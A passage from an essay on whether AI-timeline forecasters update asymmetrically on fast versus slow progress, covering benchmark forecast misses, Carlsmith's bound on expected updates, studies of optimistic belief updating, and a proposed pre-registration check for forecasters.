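Todd's figures for the first two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. He gave the mathematics milestone a 7% chance by December 2027. One of his mistakes was to think of benchmark progress in percentage points. Scores usually follow a path on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may soon improve rapidly.

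Forecasters who had underestimated the pace of progress should have moved their timelines earlier, and honest correction would produce a run of such moves. This is good evidence against the charge that forecasters in general react unevenly, but weaker evidence about the people Tadepalli had in mind. It comes from superforecasters and the general public, who did not write *AI 2027*, and its authors found that progress had been somewhat slower than in their scenario.

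The misses also count as little more than one large error, because anyone who expected the faster trend of 2024 to fade was wrong about several benchmarks at once. And not every forecast was too slow. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### Sceptics by the same standard

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". An even-handed sceptic who had dismissed the forecast should now raise the probability of other achievements they dismissed with similar confidence, especially in fields where a computer can check the answers. They can still forecast no AGI in 2027, because the mathematics results provide little evidence about that.

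According to Carlsmith, nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability will ever be x times as high, because otherwise the average of their future probabilities would exceed their present one. This limit applies to very confident people on either side. A sceptic who gives a 1% chance of a SAR by 2030 must be at least 90% sure that they will never see evidence that takes them to 10%, and someone who is 99% sure of a SAR by 2030 must also be at least 90% sure that they will never drop to 90%.

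Carlsmith also recalls someone in 2018 who would accept observations as a reason to worry more about AI, but would accept only theory as a reason to worry less. Sceptics make a version of this mistake when they treat each failed company project as proof of a general limit and each success as a special case. The admission of error added to *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* shows that not all sceptics do this.

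People with long timelines have also moved their forecasts by many years. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys taken a year apart, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Years are a misleading unit for comparing these shifts with Kokotajlo's, which were much smaller. If a forecast gains only one percentage point a year around its median, a rise of 13 points in the probability of AI by a given date moves the median by 13 years. If it gains 20 points a year, the same rise moves the median by about eight months.

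### Good news, bad news

Psychologists have tested whether people learn more from good news than from bad. In a 2011 experiment, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked people to estimate their own risk of misfortunes such as illness and burglary, then told them the average risk for people like them. People revised their estimates substantially when the average was better than they had expected, but less when it was worse.

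David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) found something similar when they gave students information about their rank among peers in intelligence and attractiveness. The students used favourable comparisons roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but tended to discount unfavourable ones. Brown and Chan likewise found that people changed their wage expectations more after offers that were better than expected.

Punit Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that the result about misfortunes is a statistical artefact, because a perfectly rational person can produce the same pattern. Suppose someone believes that the average risk of an illness is 20% and has good reason to think their own odds are double the average, so they put their own risk at 33%. If they learn that the average is 10%, their estimate of their own risk should fall by 15 points, to 18%. If they learn that the average is 30%, their estimate should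 rise by 13 points, to 46%. They were wrong about the average by ten points in both cases, yet the good news rightly moved them more. Shah and colleagues ran five experiments that compared people with the Bayesian standard and found no evidence of optimistic updating.

Comparing how many years a forecast moved after fast and slow news can also mislead, because equal evidence can move a date by unequal amounts. A critic should instead compare changes in the odds for a fixed date.

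Even if the psychological effect is real, it does not straightforwardly support Tadepalli's charge. People who fear early AI should play down fast news, because it is bad news for them, but he accuses them of the opposite. The effect would fit his charge better if forecasters treated news as good when it helped their reputations. Someone who has publicly predicted short timelines looks wiser after fast news, even if they dread the outcome, and a well-known sceptic looks wiser after a disappointing model. But the experiments were about people's own health, looks and wages, not forecasts about a technology on which the forecaster's reputation depends.

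### Catching a lean before the news arrives

A forecaster can check for a bias toward fast or slow news with a single question, without waiting years for results. Before METR publishes its next estimate of the pace of progress, the forecaster writes down the chance that it will exceed some figure, and their probability of a SAR by the end of 2028 if it does and if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster now gives 60% and sees an even chance that the estimate will be above twice the old pace. If a high estimate would take them to 75%, a low one must take them to 45%, because the two forecasts have to average 60%. Someone who writes 75% and 58% plans to react strongly to fast news and barely to slow news. Their answers average 66.5%, so either they should raise their forecast today or they have misjudged one of the reactions. A sceptic who writes 62% and 40% has the opposite problem, with an average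 of 51%.

The check cannot show whether the 60% is reasonable, and people may not react as they said they would. But if they publish both numbers, others can compare what they said with how they actually react after METR reports. That comparison would be better evidence of asymmetry than anyone has produced about the updates of November 2026.
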